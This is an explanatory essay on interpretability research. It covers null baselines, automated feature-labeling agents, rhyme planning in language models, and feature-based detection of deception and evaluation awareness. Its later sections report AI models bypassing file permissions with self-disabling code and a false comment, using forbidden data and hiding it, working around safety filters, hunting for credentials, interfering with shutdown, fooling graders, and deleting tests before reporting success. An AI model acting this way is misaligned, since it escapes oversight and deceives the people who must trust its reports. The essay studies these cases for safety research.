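In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain that appeared to respond, because the researchers had tested many locations without correcting for the fact that some would appear to respond by chance. Méloux and colleagues argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) that interpretability researchers need similar safeguards. Their examples include label scores for random transformers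 and alignment maps that fit untrained networks.

They recommend comparing every result with a null, a system that lacks the mechanism in question. For instance, one could apply the same method to B randomised copies of the network and count how many score at least as well as the real one:

$$\hat{p}=\frac{1+\#\{\text{copies that score at least as well}\}}{B+1}$$

If 3 of 100 copies do as well, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 copies, the lowest possible p is 1/21, just below the usual cutoff of 0.05.

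*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to probes, using 100 randomised copies of the network. Probes for whether a film review was positive did better than guessing at every layer of BERT, but the researchers couldn't distinguish them from probes on random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed only in the middle layers. Probes on the other layers can fail even when the information is there, because much of it is already in the embeddings and survives in a random network. A random copy that keeps the embeddings tests what the later layers add, while a fully random copy tests what training adds overall, so researchers have to choose the comparison that fits their claim.

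These comparisons don't require retraining the language model, and for probes they take little compute. Labels take more, because each random copy needs its own autoencoder. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one graphics processor for each autoencoder, so 20 would take ten days. Using smaller autoencoders could shorten this, provided that the real network's autoencoder is the same size.

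Some researchers would reply that explanations only have to be useful. The paper answers that a test of usefulness also needs a null, because a random system might do just as well. It exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses. This exemption covers much of what people do with labels, such as searching a large list of features for ones worth studying, but it doesn't cover treating the label as a finding.

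### Agents that test their own labels

By 2026, researchers were using language models to design the experiments as well as to write the labels. *FIND* (2023), by Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, was an early test of this idea. It used a collection of artificial functions that resemble network components and come with correct descriptions. An agent (a language model that chooses its own next steps) could try inputs, see the outputs and revise its description. It often described the general behaviour correctly but missed local details, as a broad label such as "years" does.

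Haklay and colleagues instead tested an agent's explanations against published circuits, including the one for naming the indirect object. The agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, could look at attention patterns, patch activations and see which words a component favoured, and it used these tools about 14 times per component. A second language model then matched each explanation to one of the published roles. The agent did fairly well, but no better overall than the same model writing explanations in one step from a fixed set of results.

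They found several problems with the test. The published roles can be wrong or incomplete. Earlier researchers had called head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous token head, but in 150 ordinary texts it attended most to the previous word only 42% of the time. Claude also seemed to remember the published answer to at least one task, and could guess others from superficial cues. The matching is also fairly easy. One of the circuits has only two published roles, so random matching would be right half the time.

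Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a test that needs no published answers. It checks whether components with similar descriptions can replace one another in the model. The test could show that an agent has grouped the components correctly, but two interchangeable components could still share a wrong description.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, built an agent that tries to find errors in its own labels. For each label, it writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't. The similar texts test precision much better than random passages that don't activate the feature. The agent scores the label on seven measures and revises it. One feature's first label was about expressions of knowledge in technology and troubleshooting. The revised labels added that the texts were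 in informal French. For another feature, the labels "coding snippets and equations" and "terms related to medical research" did about equally well, so the agent reported that the feature may have more than one meaning.

A revised label ranked first for 63.5% of features when GPT-4o mini wrote the labels, 79.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83.3% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But up to four revised labels competed with one original, so a revised label would rank first up to 80% of the time by chance. The revised labels are often close variants of one another, which could bring the chance figure nearer to 50%, so it isn't clear how much the revisions helped. Comparing only the final label with the original, on new texts, would be a better test.

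Another approach is to train models whose parts are easier to label. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a model in which only a few neurons are active at a time. Its labels scored 0.866, compared with 0.605 for an ordinary model that predicted text equally well and 0.667 for one of the same width. Each label was tested on ten passages that activated the neuron and ten that did not. The improvement is large, but the label "years" scored close to 0.866 in the earlier example, where the neuron was silent on 40% of the passages that mentioned a year.

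## Does a language model plan its rhymes?

A feature labeled "rabbit" is easy to interpret when it is active on the word "rabbit", but harder when the text hasn't mentioned rabbits yet. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, describe a harder case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They gave the model the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

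The researchers found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break before the second line. They had expected the model to improvise, combining the need for a rhyme with the subject of carrots only at the last word.

One explanation is that the model chooses a target word and writes towards it. Another is that "grab it" sets off associations with similar-sounding words, which may help to choose the last word but don't shape the rest of the line. The model might also improvise after all, with the early features playing no part. These explanations make different predictions:

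| | Target chosen in advance | Early association | Improvisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features for possible rhymes are active at the line break | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| Changing those features changes the last word | Yes | Possibly | No |
| Changing them also changes the earlier words to suit the new ending | Yes | No | No |

### Tracing a circuit in a substitute model

Because single neurons are hard to label, Lindsey and colleagues traced the circuit in a substitute model, which replaces Claude's MLP neurons with 30 million learned features. The features come from a cross-layer transcoder. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder takes what enters an MLP layer and predicts what comes out. In the cross-layer version, a feature can also contribute to the output of later MLP layers. Leaving out a constant, the substitute treats each layer's output as

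$$\text{MLP output}=\sum_j z_j d_j+e$$

Here z_j is how active feature j is, d_j is what it adds to this layer's output, and the error term e is the part of that output the features don't reproduce. Including e makes the substitute's output match Claude's on that prompt, but nobody can interpret the part of the calculation that passes through e.

The substitute also copies where Claude's attention heads attend on the prompt and keeps it fixed. The input to each feature is then a sum of separate contributions from earlier features. For example, if a feature that promotes "rabbit" receives a total input of 10, the researchers can work out that 4 came from a feature at the line break. They work backwards from the output and keep the largest contributions to produce a diagram called an attribution graph.

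In the graph for the last word, features for the sound of "it" activate the "rabbit" and "habit" features at the line break. These then activate features that promote "rabbit" at the end of the line. In the graph for the word "like", in the middle of the line, the same "rabbit" features promote features for comparisons, which are active before phrases such as "like a".

The graph treats attention as fixed, which is a serious limitation because it shows what information the heads carried but not why they attended where they did. In another example from the same work, the graph missed an important step in finding the opposite of a word because that step worked by changing where heads attended. Lindsey and colleagues also report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples come from these successes. They treat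 a graph as a hypothesis to test by intervening on Claude itself.

### Suppressing one word and injecting another

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model tended to end the next line with "habit" instead. The middle of the line also changed, to "His hunger was a powerful habit", which dropped the comparison to a rabbit.

The researchers also suppressed both candidates and injected a feature for "green", which they had found in another poem. They tried this at each position in turn, and it affected the last word only when done at the line break. If the injected feature had only made "green" a more likely output, injecting it just before the last word should have worked at least as well. This suggests that later parts of the model use the target represented at the line break in particular.

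The change in the last word is evidence against improvisation, and because the middle of the line also changed, a mere association is less likely. But suppressing a feature here meant setting it to a negative multiple of its normal value, which can steer the model away from "rabbit" as well as remove the feature's usual contribution. Plain ablation would be a cleaner test of what the model normally does.

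To test whether the effect was general, Lindsey and colleagues injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. This figure counts only last words, so it can't distinguish a plan from an association that influences the ending. The evidence that the rest of the line adapts comes from individual examples, which vary. After a first line about moonlight, the model originally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "rabbit" injected, it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit", which prepares for the new ending. In a poem about a bot, injecting "green" produced "who tried to be helpful and green", which hardly prepares for it. One of the successes they print ends with "a timid hare" instead of "rabbit", so the "rabbit" feature seems to represent a meaning as well as a word.

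"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports features for a planned word in only about half of the poems investigated. The transcoder may have missed these features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan.

### What counts as a plan

Information about a later word in a model's activations isn't enough to show that the model planned that word. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its later outputs, but the task needs no planning. They also trained probes to predict which animal a model would introduce in the next sentence of a story. The probes worked fairly well on some models. But when the researchers replaced all the activations at the end of the prompt with those from a prompt that led to another animal, the model switched to that animal less than 10% of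 the time.

One definition of planning sets two conditions, forward planning and backward planning. In forward planning, a representation of a word or concept causes the model to produce it later, beyond the next word. In backward planning, the same representation causes the model to write a context in which that word fits. Suppose a model represents "Austin" while reading "The capital of Texas", then outputs "is Austin". This could be forward planning, but it is backward planning only if the representation also helped to produce "is". That is unlikely, because "is" would fit any capital.

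The choice between "a" and "an" is a simple case that meets both conditions. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to output "an" before it outputs "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders to study Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest models always chose "a", while the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. Ablating features for the planned noun made the models worse at these cases, and amplifying those features fivefold made the models better.

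Noun features such as "accountant" act mostly through other features, rather than directly raising the score of a word such as "an". When the researchers held all the other features fixed, changing the noun features had much less effect. The model might also treat "an accountant" as a single unit, but that kind of explanation is less plausible for "there is 1 dog left", where the models with 8 billion parameters or more made the verb agree with a number they hadn't written yet.

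### The carrot couplet in a smaller model

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition of planning. It requires a feature that promotes one specific later word, the target. Suppressing that feature at an earlier position must change the next word, change at least one word between that position and the target, and remove the target from the output.

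They gave the carrot couplet to a version of Gemma 2 2B trained further to follow instructions, and it answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They found nothing in the model that met their definition at any point in the line. Features promoting "habit" affected the output only at the last word, where cues about sound and compulsion ("had to grab") seem to have combined. Lindsey and colleagues had expected to find this in Claude. The negative result is limited evidence because it comes from one poem and because the autoencoders covered only MLP layers and may have missed features for a planned word.

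The same model did meet the definition on some programming tasks. Of 60 tasks it solved, Nainani and colleagues classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and left the rest unclassified. In one planning case, the model had to sort pairs by their second element, and its code contained "x[1]". A feature promoting "1" was already active when the model was about to write an earlier comma. When that feature was suppressed, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the "1" never appeared.

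The three requirements are less independent than they look in this example. Once the model closes the bracket, it has no place to write the rest of the instruction, so the "1" disappears whether or not it was a target. A feature that promoted the comma for some other reason would have passed the same suppression test. The evidence for a plan therefore depends heavily on the feature's link to "1", and the researchers found that some features passed even though only one of the ten words they promoted most was relevant.

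### Rhyme sounds in 23 models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, object that the evidence from Claude consists of a few persuasive examples that outsiders can't check because the model is closed. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using a method that needs no transcoder. Their definition of planning also has a forward and a backward part, but the target can be a rhyme sound instead of a word. Planning counts as successful only if the words in the middle make the target more likely.

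To change a rhyme from "-ing" to "-ight", they took a model's average activation at the end of lines with each rhyme and calculated

$$s=1.5\,(\bar{x}_{\text{-ight}}-\bar{x}_{\text{-ing}})$$

The researchers then added s to the activation at one position. Gemma 2 9B normally followed a line ending in "a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With s added, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". In most models, adding s produced the new rhyme about as often as the models rhymed correctly without it.

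Maar and colleagues count this as forward planning, but a model that improvised could pass the test too. Every model responded to steering at the last word of the first line, usually in the lower layers. Making the activation at "wing" resemble the activation at "light" is close to changing the word the model has to rhyme with. A model that used that activation to pick a rhyme only at the end of the second line would also switch to "-ight". Steering at the line break, where Lindsey and colleagues found Claude's candidate rhymes, had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

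Their test of backward planning is more informative. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, leaving something like "Soaring above bathed in a golden", and had each model finish it. All 23 models produced the original rhyme sound more often than chance. This could partly be because the two lines share a subject, since a poem about stars may well end in "light" without any planning. But lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines led to theirs, even though the subject of the first line no longer favoured the right sound.

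In Gemma 2 9B, the researchers traced much of the effect to two attention heads that attend to the last word of the first line and to the line break. In four couplets, patching only these heads reproduced 59% to 93% of the steering effect on the choice between the old and new continuations. The heads attend to those two positions throughout the second line but usually affect the output only near the end of the line.

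### Looking back for the rhyme

Hanna and Ameisen found a circuit in the larger Qwen-3 models that acts mostly late in the line. Features that detect the approaching end of a line of verse make attention heads attend to the end of the first line. The heads carry the rhyme sound forward, and the model outputs a word with that sound. An attribution graph treats attention patterns as fixed, so Hanna and Ameisen tested the attention step separately. When they suppressed the features that detect the approaching end, all but the smallest model rhymed less than 20% of the time on couplets where the models had always rhymed before.

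The researchers also swapped one rhyme sound for another at the end of the first line. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. For comparison, the 14-billion-parameter model produced ordinary rhymes about 60% of the time. The swap also changed the middle of the second line by more than random variation would explain.

To test whether the changed words in the middle of the line led towards the new rhyme, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original and the steered lines and let the model finish them with the steering still on. The model reached the new rhyme about equally often from both. So a model can change the words in the middle without writing towards the new target, which is a reason for caution about the Claude examples. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that these models plan forward but show little backward planning in couplets.

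The researchers did see hints of planning over a few words. In some couplets, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". When they amplified features like this in the middle of children's stories, the largest model sometimes produced a fitting phrase, such as "had a recurring dream" when the feature was for "dream". Only about 10% of its attempts were coherent, contained the word and led up to it.

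### How far the studies agree

| Study | What counts as planning | Result for rhymes |
|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | No formal test, but early features for a word should influence both that word and the words before it | Planned-word features in about half the poems in Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Nainani and colleagues | Suppressing features for one specific later word changes the path and removes the word | None for the carrot couplet in Gemma 2 2B |
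| Maar and colleagues | An early representation leads to the target, and the words in between make the target likelier | Present in all 23 models, but weaker in small ones |
| Hanna and Ameisen | An early representation causes the target and a context that fits it | Forward planning in larger Qwen-3 models, little backward planning |

A difference in method could explain why the last two results seem to conflict, even though both studies include Qwen-3 models. Maar and colleagues removed the first line before testing whether the second led to the rhyme, while Hanna and Ameisen left it in place. When the first line is present, the model can look back and find the rhyme sound however the second line is worded, which could hide a small contribution from the wording. When the first line is removed, even a small contribution can raise the score above chance. Both sets of results would fit if the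 models have a weak tendency to write towards a rhyme sound but rely heavily on looking back for it.

The carrot couplet shows a whole line built around one chosen word more clearly than any of the work on open models does. Claude may be better at planning than those models, or the example may be unusually clear. Repeating the test that removes the first line, this time on Claude's steered lines, would help decide between these explanations because it would measure how well each line prepares for its new ending.

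### Why training might produce early targets

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training does little to encourage planning. If a model fails to predict "an" during training, the text supplies "an" anyway before the model has to predict "accountant", so the mistake doesn't carry forward. Reinforcement learning, in which a model continues from text it has generated, might reward planning more. They haven't tested this.

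Training on text could still favour features that represent a later word before the model reaches it. A human poet who has "rabbit" in mind may write "like a starving" to lead up to it, so a model that guesses the ending early will predict the middle of the line better. In that case, the selected function of these features would be to predict what a writer with a plan will write next, and they would guide the model's own writing as a consequence.

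Comparing models before and after instruction tuning provides only indirect evidence. Maar and colleagues found stronger signs of planning after tuning, but the tuned models also rhymed better. Nainani and colleagues gave the untuned version of Gemma 2 2B the tasks they had classified as planning or improvisation, and it solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. The untuned model often had targets too, but sometimes the wrong ones. On one task, features promoting a minus sign competed with those for the correct formula, and suppressing the minus-sign features made the model give the right answer.

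## Reading deception and awareness of testing from internal features

Researchers can check a claim about a planned rhyme against the line the model writes next. It is harder to check whether a model meant to mislead someone, because a lie and an honest mistake can have the same wording. Developers have therefore started to look for signs of deception in a model's features. Anthropic publishes some of what it finds in its system cards, the reports that accompany its new models.

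### What an active "deception" feature can mean

Suppose a model is summarising a company's emails, and a feature labelled "deception" is active as it writes. The activity could mean at least four things:

| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The emails are about deception | The feature is just as active when the model reads about a stranger's fraud |
| The model represents its own summary as deceptive | For the same emails, the feature is active when the summary is misleading and inactive when it is accurate |
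| The feature helps to cause the misleading summary | Suppressing it makes the summary accurate, and suppressing unrelated features equally strongly doesn't |
| The model aims to mislead the reader | The model changes its methods to keep the reader misled, and stops when misleading the reader would achieve nothing |

Researchers label a feature mostly from the texts that activate it, so the label alone supports only a claim about the feature's topic. Even when a feature helps cause a false statement, the model might have no aim beyond agreeing with its user.

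Researchers infer a model's aims mainly by changing the circumstances and checking whether its behaviour still follows the supposed goal. In 2025, the research group Palisade reported that some models working through maths problems interfered with a script that was about to shut them down, which looked like self-preservation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, studied Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in the same set-up. Its written reasoning suggested that it saw the maths problems as its main task and the shutdown as an obstacle. When they told the model that allowing the shutdown took priority, it stopped interfering, and so did two OpenAI models. The models might still have a weak preference for survival that clear instructions override, but conflicting instructions are enough to explain the behaviour.

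### Concealment in Claude Mythos Preview

In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic describes using features to monitor the model during training. It selected features for concepts such as deception and flagged transcripts in which one of them was active at or above the 99th percentile of a reference set. It then discarded groups of transcripts in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it.

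The remaining transcripts can still be misleading. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while the model planned to empty some files. The task was to delete them, but a bug had left the model without a deletion tool, and emptying them was a valid solution.

The most serious examples are two cover-ups by earlier versions of the model during use inside Anthropic. In one, the model lacked permission to edit some files. It found a way around this by inserting code into a configuration file. The code would run with privileges the model wasn't supposed to have and then disable itself. In a comment in the code, the model gave the innocent reason that this would keep later file comparisons clean. Features for strategic manipulation and for concealed or deceptive actions were active at different points as the model did this.

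In the other case, the model was told not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. It wrote a search that was too broad and returned the answer. The model submitted the answer without disclosing where it came from, and widened the margin of error so that it would look "tight but not implausibly tight". No worrying features were active when it wrote the search. Features for cheating became active once the answer appeared, and features for avoiding suspicion became active as it chose the margin.

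The change partway through the database transcript is good evidence that the model represented the later steps differently from the accidental search. But the best evidence of an aim is the model's written reasoning, since choosing a margin that looks plausible makes sense only if someone might be suspicious. In the other case the written reason is innocent, so the interpretation depends more on the features. Interpreting them requires knowing how often they are active when the model removes temporary files for ordinary reasons.

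Anthropic also used an activation verbaliser, a version of the model trained to describe the activations at one word in ordinary language. It described the self-removing code as a "cleanup to avoid detection". This is the verbaliser's interpretation of the activations, not a confession by the model. Anthropic warns that a verbaliser can invent details, and puts more trust in concepts that the verbaliser mentions at many positions. Repetition helps against random errors, but it helps less if the verbaliser tends to describe bad intent in any transcript involving passwords and permissions.

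A third transcript shows why it matters to distinguish representing an act from aiming at it. A safety filter had stopped the model from writing a dangerous setting into a script, so the model left a place for the user to add it later. Features for secrecy, evasion and policy violations were active, although the text mentioned none of these. Yet the verbaliser's descriptions suggested that the model regarded the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the features tracked the model getting around a check, but not a belief that doing so was wrong. The filter blocked the workaround too, and the model then wrote a clean script.

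The same caution applies to a later model, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic says its analyses of the model's internals indicate that Mythos 5 is aware, while taking some reckless actions, that they are transgressive. If this evidence comes from features of this kind, it supports a claim about what the model represents, but it doesn't show that the model takes an action because it is forbidden.

### Amplifying and suppressing the same feature

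Researchers can find out what a feature causes by amplifying or suppressing it, which they call steering. In one transcript, Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for login credentials that it hadn't been given, and a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active. When Anthropic suppressed the feature, the model searched for credentials less often and did the task by ordinary means. Amplifying the feature also made the searches less frequent, but because the model called the task unsafe and refused.

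Someone who only suppressed the feature would conclude that it promotes the search, while someone who only amplified it would conclude that it prevents the search. Anthropic suggests that weak activity evokes the risky option, while strong activity also evokes its bad associations. As this account predicts, moderate amplification in some other cases made the bad action more common before stronger amplification led to refusals. Anthropic also points out that the ten emotion directions most similar to the feature are all negative, such as "disgusted". But the closest three had a similarity of only 0.13, where 1 means the same direction, so this supports the account only slightly.

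Emotion directions also affected destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. Anthropic cut off real transcripts just before a destructive action and had the model continue them. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often, while steering towards frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. Without steering, positive emotion directions were also more active before destructive actions than before harmless pauses for thought in similar transcripts. This suggests that too little deliberation can cause destructive actions even if the model has no wish to do harm.

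Anthropic also tried to find out whether training had produced the bad behaviour. It took another set of transcripts containing various kinds of misaligned action and cut each one off just before the action. It then compared how the model continued them before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Cheating on tasks and overeager actions were more common after post-training, but deception and concealment were slightly less common. Anthropic traced some of the bad behaviour to training examples that had rewarded very similar behaviour. It had little success tracing the changes to particular features, partly because a feature's effects often changed during training.

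### Did Claude Sonnet 4.5 behave well because it recognised tests?

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so the test could make the model look safer than it is. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, often wrote that a scenario looked like a test, and models that write this rarely go on to do anything harmful. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* examines whether the model also recognised tests without saying so. As far as Anthropic knows, this was the first time anyone had audited a leading model's internals before its release.

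Researchers used features from a sparse autoencoder to compare the model early in post-training with the finished model. They tested both on scenarios designed to tempt the model into misbehaving, which Anthropic calls honeypots. Several of the ten features whose activity increased most on these scenarios were related to fake or fictional content. Feature activity on ordinary documents changed very little. For the main set of honeypots, the researchers measured activity only on the prompts, so the features weren't just reacting to the model's own remarks about tests.

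One of these features had the label "fake or suspicious content". The label could mean that the model represents the scenario itself as fake, or that it represents something in the scenario as fraudulent. Many honeypots give the model an opportunity to falsify records or destroy evidence. If the feature responds to fraud, suppressing it could make the model behave worse by making it less alert to wrongdoing, regardless of whether it represented the scenario as a test.

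The researchers tested ten features and four directions by suppressing each one in turn. They made the directions from pairs of prompts. For one direction, they subtracted the activations on "The following is a real scenario" from those on "The following is a fictional scenario". Neither sentence mentions good or bad behaviour, so the direction is less likely to represent wrongdoing.

| Scenarios | Model said it was a test | Misaligned actions normally | Misaligned actions after suppression | The older Claude Sonnet 4 |
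|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9% | About 11% |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | |

On the honeypots, suppressing any of the ten features or four directions made the model mention tests less often, but only some of these suppressions made it misbehave. As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random features equally strongly. This reduced mentions of tests less and produced no misaligned actions, so disturbing the model doesn't fully explain the results. However, the control matches only the original ten features in strength, because the researchers didn't scale the four directions to the same size.

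That matters for Anthropic's most striking example, which came from one of the four directions. The model was playing an assistant at a company and had a chance to delete incriminating files before an inspection. Normally it refused without mentioning a test. With the direction for "testing" suppressed, it deleted the files during its routine work and wrote nothing about whether it should. Anthropic suggests that the model may have slipped into doing whatever the scenario made available, or that the steering may have damaged its reasoning.

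A different experiment exaggerated the differences between Sonnet 4.5 and an older model:

$$\text{amplified logit}=\text{new}+\alpha(\text{new}-\text{old})$$

If the logit for "test" rose from 2 in the old model to 3 in the new one, setting α to 1 raises it to 4. The amplified model mentioned tests more often than Sonnet 4.5 did, and often earlier in its answer. Anthropic takes this as a hint that Sonnet 4.5 may represent a scenario as a test even when it is unlikely to say so. The result could also just mean that the new model is slightly more inclined to write about tests.

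Steering shows what a feature can do, but not how much it matters in normal operation. To estimate that, the researchers took 1,000 responses from the earlier stage of training, when the model misbehaved more often. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the features predicted which ones would be misaligned only slightly better than chance, and they did even less well when the researchers used only the prompts. Most of the variation in behaviour therefore has some other source.

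Anthropic concludes that awareness of testing explains part of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour on some tests, but it found no sign of strategic deception. When steering made the model behave worse, it mostly complied with harmful instructions rather than pursuing goals of its own. Recognising a test might simply make the model's ethical principles more salient. The UK AI Security Institute had found that Sonnet 4.5 was not especially good at recognising tests when asked, compared with earlier models. Anthropic reconciles the two results by suggesting that the model already had the ability and that training made it use that ability more readily.

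### Unspoken awareness in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic tried to measure how often Mythos Preview represents a situation as a test. It used automated audits, in which another model invents scenarios and plays the user. Researchers removed transcripts that openly mentioned testing and applied the verbaliser just before each of Mythos Preview's turns. A language model then judged whether the verbaliser's description suggested a test.

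In the audits, 7.6% of turns showed awareness of testing, mostly unspoken, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. As a control, the researchers examined about 2,700 turns from programming sessions inside Anthropic, and only seven (about 0.3%) showed any. So the method doesn't find such awareness everywhere, but programming sessions differ from audits in many ways besides being real. In one audit, a bank customer's questions hinted at suicidal thoughts, and the model gently offered crisis resources while the verbaliser described a safety test. Real conversations of that kind would be a better control, and Anthropic accepts that false alarms may be more common when the stakes are high.

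The researchers also used pairs of prompts to build a probe for awareness of testing. It was noisy, and its results correlated only weakly with those of the verbaliser. If two instruments meant to measure the same thing often disagree, at least one is often wrong. The probe and the verbaliser agreed on all four examples that Anthropic prints.

When the researchers suppressed three directions related to tests and monitoring in an earlier version of the model, misaligned behaviour increased moderately but remained less common than in Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 without steering. The largest increase was in helping people with misuse. Deception barely changed, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. The control was better than the one for Sonnet 4.5 because the researchers built it in the same way as the suppressed directions, using pairs of sentences unrelated to tests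 or monitoring, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

Anthropic had found much the same in Opus 4.6. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes another explanation Anthropic gave at the time: considering whether it is being tested may be part of how the model recognises misuse. The model would then do this with real users too, and the test results wouldn't make it look safer than it is. thezvi says this shouldn't be hard to check. One way would be to look for the same activity during real attempts at misuse.

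Anthropic also reports two training episodes in which the model seemed to take a grader into account. In one, it was told not to use macros (small automated scripts) but used them anyway, and added a variable, "No_macro_used=True", that had no function in the program. Even without looking inside the model, the obvious explanation is that it was trying to fool an automatic check.

In the other, the model deleted a test file that its changes had broken, despite instructions not to modify test files. It later reported success without mentioning the deletion. The verbaliser referred to a grader at about 10% of positions, but the researchers found no active features for graders. Anthropic is inclined to trust the verbaliser and suspects that its autoencoder was too small to contain such a feature. That may be right, but the references to a grader could also have come from the prompt, which tied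 most of the model's reward to making certain tests pass. Anthropic didn't test whether these representations affected what the model did.

### Claude Opus 5.5 and what outsiders can check

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a different measure that Anthropic had by September 2026. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model's internals connect awareness of a test to something the model chose to do. The share of transcripts scoring 6 or more was 32% for Claude Opus 5, 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 43% for the later Claude Mythos 5.2. These figures aren't comparable with the 7.6% for Mythos Preview, because that figure counts turns and doesn't require a connection to a choice.

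The new score contains a causal claim, but it is a judgement about readouts. An experiment that suppressed the model's awareness of being tested would check the claim more directly. Cheema's main complaint is that the system card for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says that the model has the best scores so far on the company's automated audit. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model maintains that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low. If awareness of testing shaped a choice in over a third of the audit transcripts, readers need to know how the model would have chosen without that awareness. It might have behaved worse, or just as well for other reasons.

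Outside evaluators, including METR and Frontier Design, tested Opus 5.5 before its release. But outsiders need a model's activations to repeat an analysis of its features, and Anthropic doesn't publish its models' weights. Most outside criticism therefore concerns the reasoning in the system cards. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic underestimates that model's awareness of testing. It also objects that the evaluating models come largely from the same family as the model under test, so they may agree because they share assumptions. This objection also applies to the Mythos Preview analysis, in which a version of the model served as the verbaliser and Claude sorted the flagged transcripts. The critique argues that some conclusions are stated more confidently than the methods justify, but it doesn't claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

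### The model's own account

Researchers could also ask a model why it did something. Barez and colleagues list models that interpret themselves as one of six research orientations in the field. But a model's answer is another candidate explanation, and it can be wrong even when there is no reason to lie.

Lindsey and colleagues found a simple example of Claude 3.5 Haiku describing its own computation incorrectly. To add 36 and 59, the model used two paths in parallel. One estimated the size of the answer, and the other worked out that it must end in 5, because 6 + 9 = 15. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and then add the tens. This is probably because it learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, but learned to do addition separately.

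*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) studies a case in which the cause of a model's answer is known. Each multiple-choice question follows a statement that an expert chose a particular option, which is always wrong. This cue made three open models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. Yet when asked to explain their answers, three of the four models in the study attributed their answers to the cue at most 1.8% of the time, and the fourth did so 6.4% of the time.

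The explanation may ignore the cue and make up a reason that fits the answer. Or the model may use the cue internally while writing the explanation but never mention it. The text is the same in both cases, so Eftekharizadeh looked at the activations and set a control for each kind of evidence:

| Evidence that the explanation uses the cue | What else could produce it | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A few components account for most of the effect | They matter for writing any fluent text | Components of equal general importance, in the same layers |
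| Patching activations from the answer into the explanation changes the explanation | Any activations from elsewhere would change it | Activations from a run with a different cue, or with neutral text |
| A direction in the activations predicts which option the cue named | The information is present but unused | A direction fitted in the same way to scrambled cue labels |

The evidence for the cue is then only the effect that remains after subtracting the control's effect:

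$$\text{specificity}=\Delta(I_C)-\Delta(I_0)$$

Here Δ is the change in the output, I_C is the intervention on the cue, and I_0 is the control. If changing the cue's direction moves the output by 10 units and changing a scrambled direction moves it by 7, at most 3 units can count as evidence about the cue.

In the three main models, every promising result failed its control. The strongest came from a direction that explained 95% of the variance in the cue. Intervening on it had a larger effect than intervening on a random direction with matching geometry in all three repetitions, but a direction fitted to scrambled labels produced 61% to 76% of the same effect. The remaining effect might be specific to the cue, but Eftekharizadeh doesn't count that as established.

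The fourth model passed one test, but Eftekharizadeh reports two problems with that result. The real and control interventions changed the model's activations by different amounts, and changing the cue also changed whether the cue agreed with the model's answer. The failures don't show that the explanations ignore the cue either, because the models might use it in a way these experiments couldn't detect.

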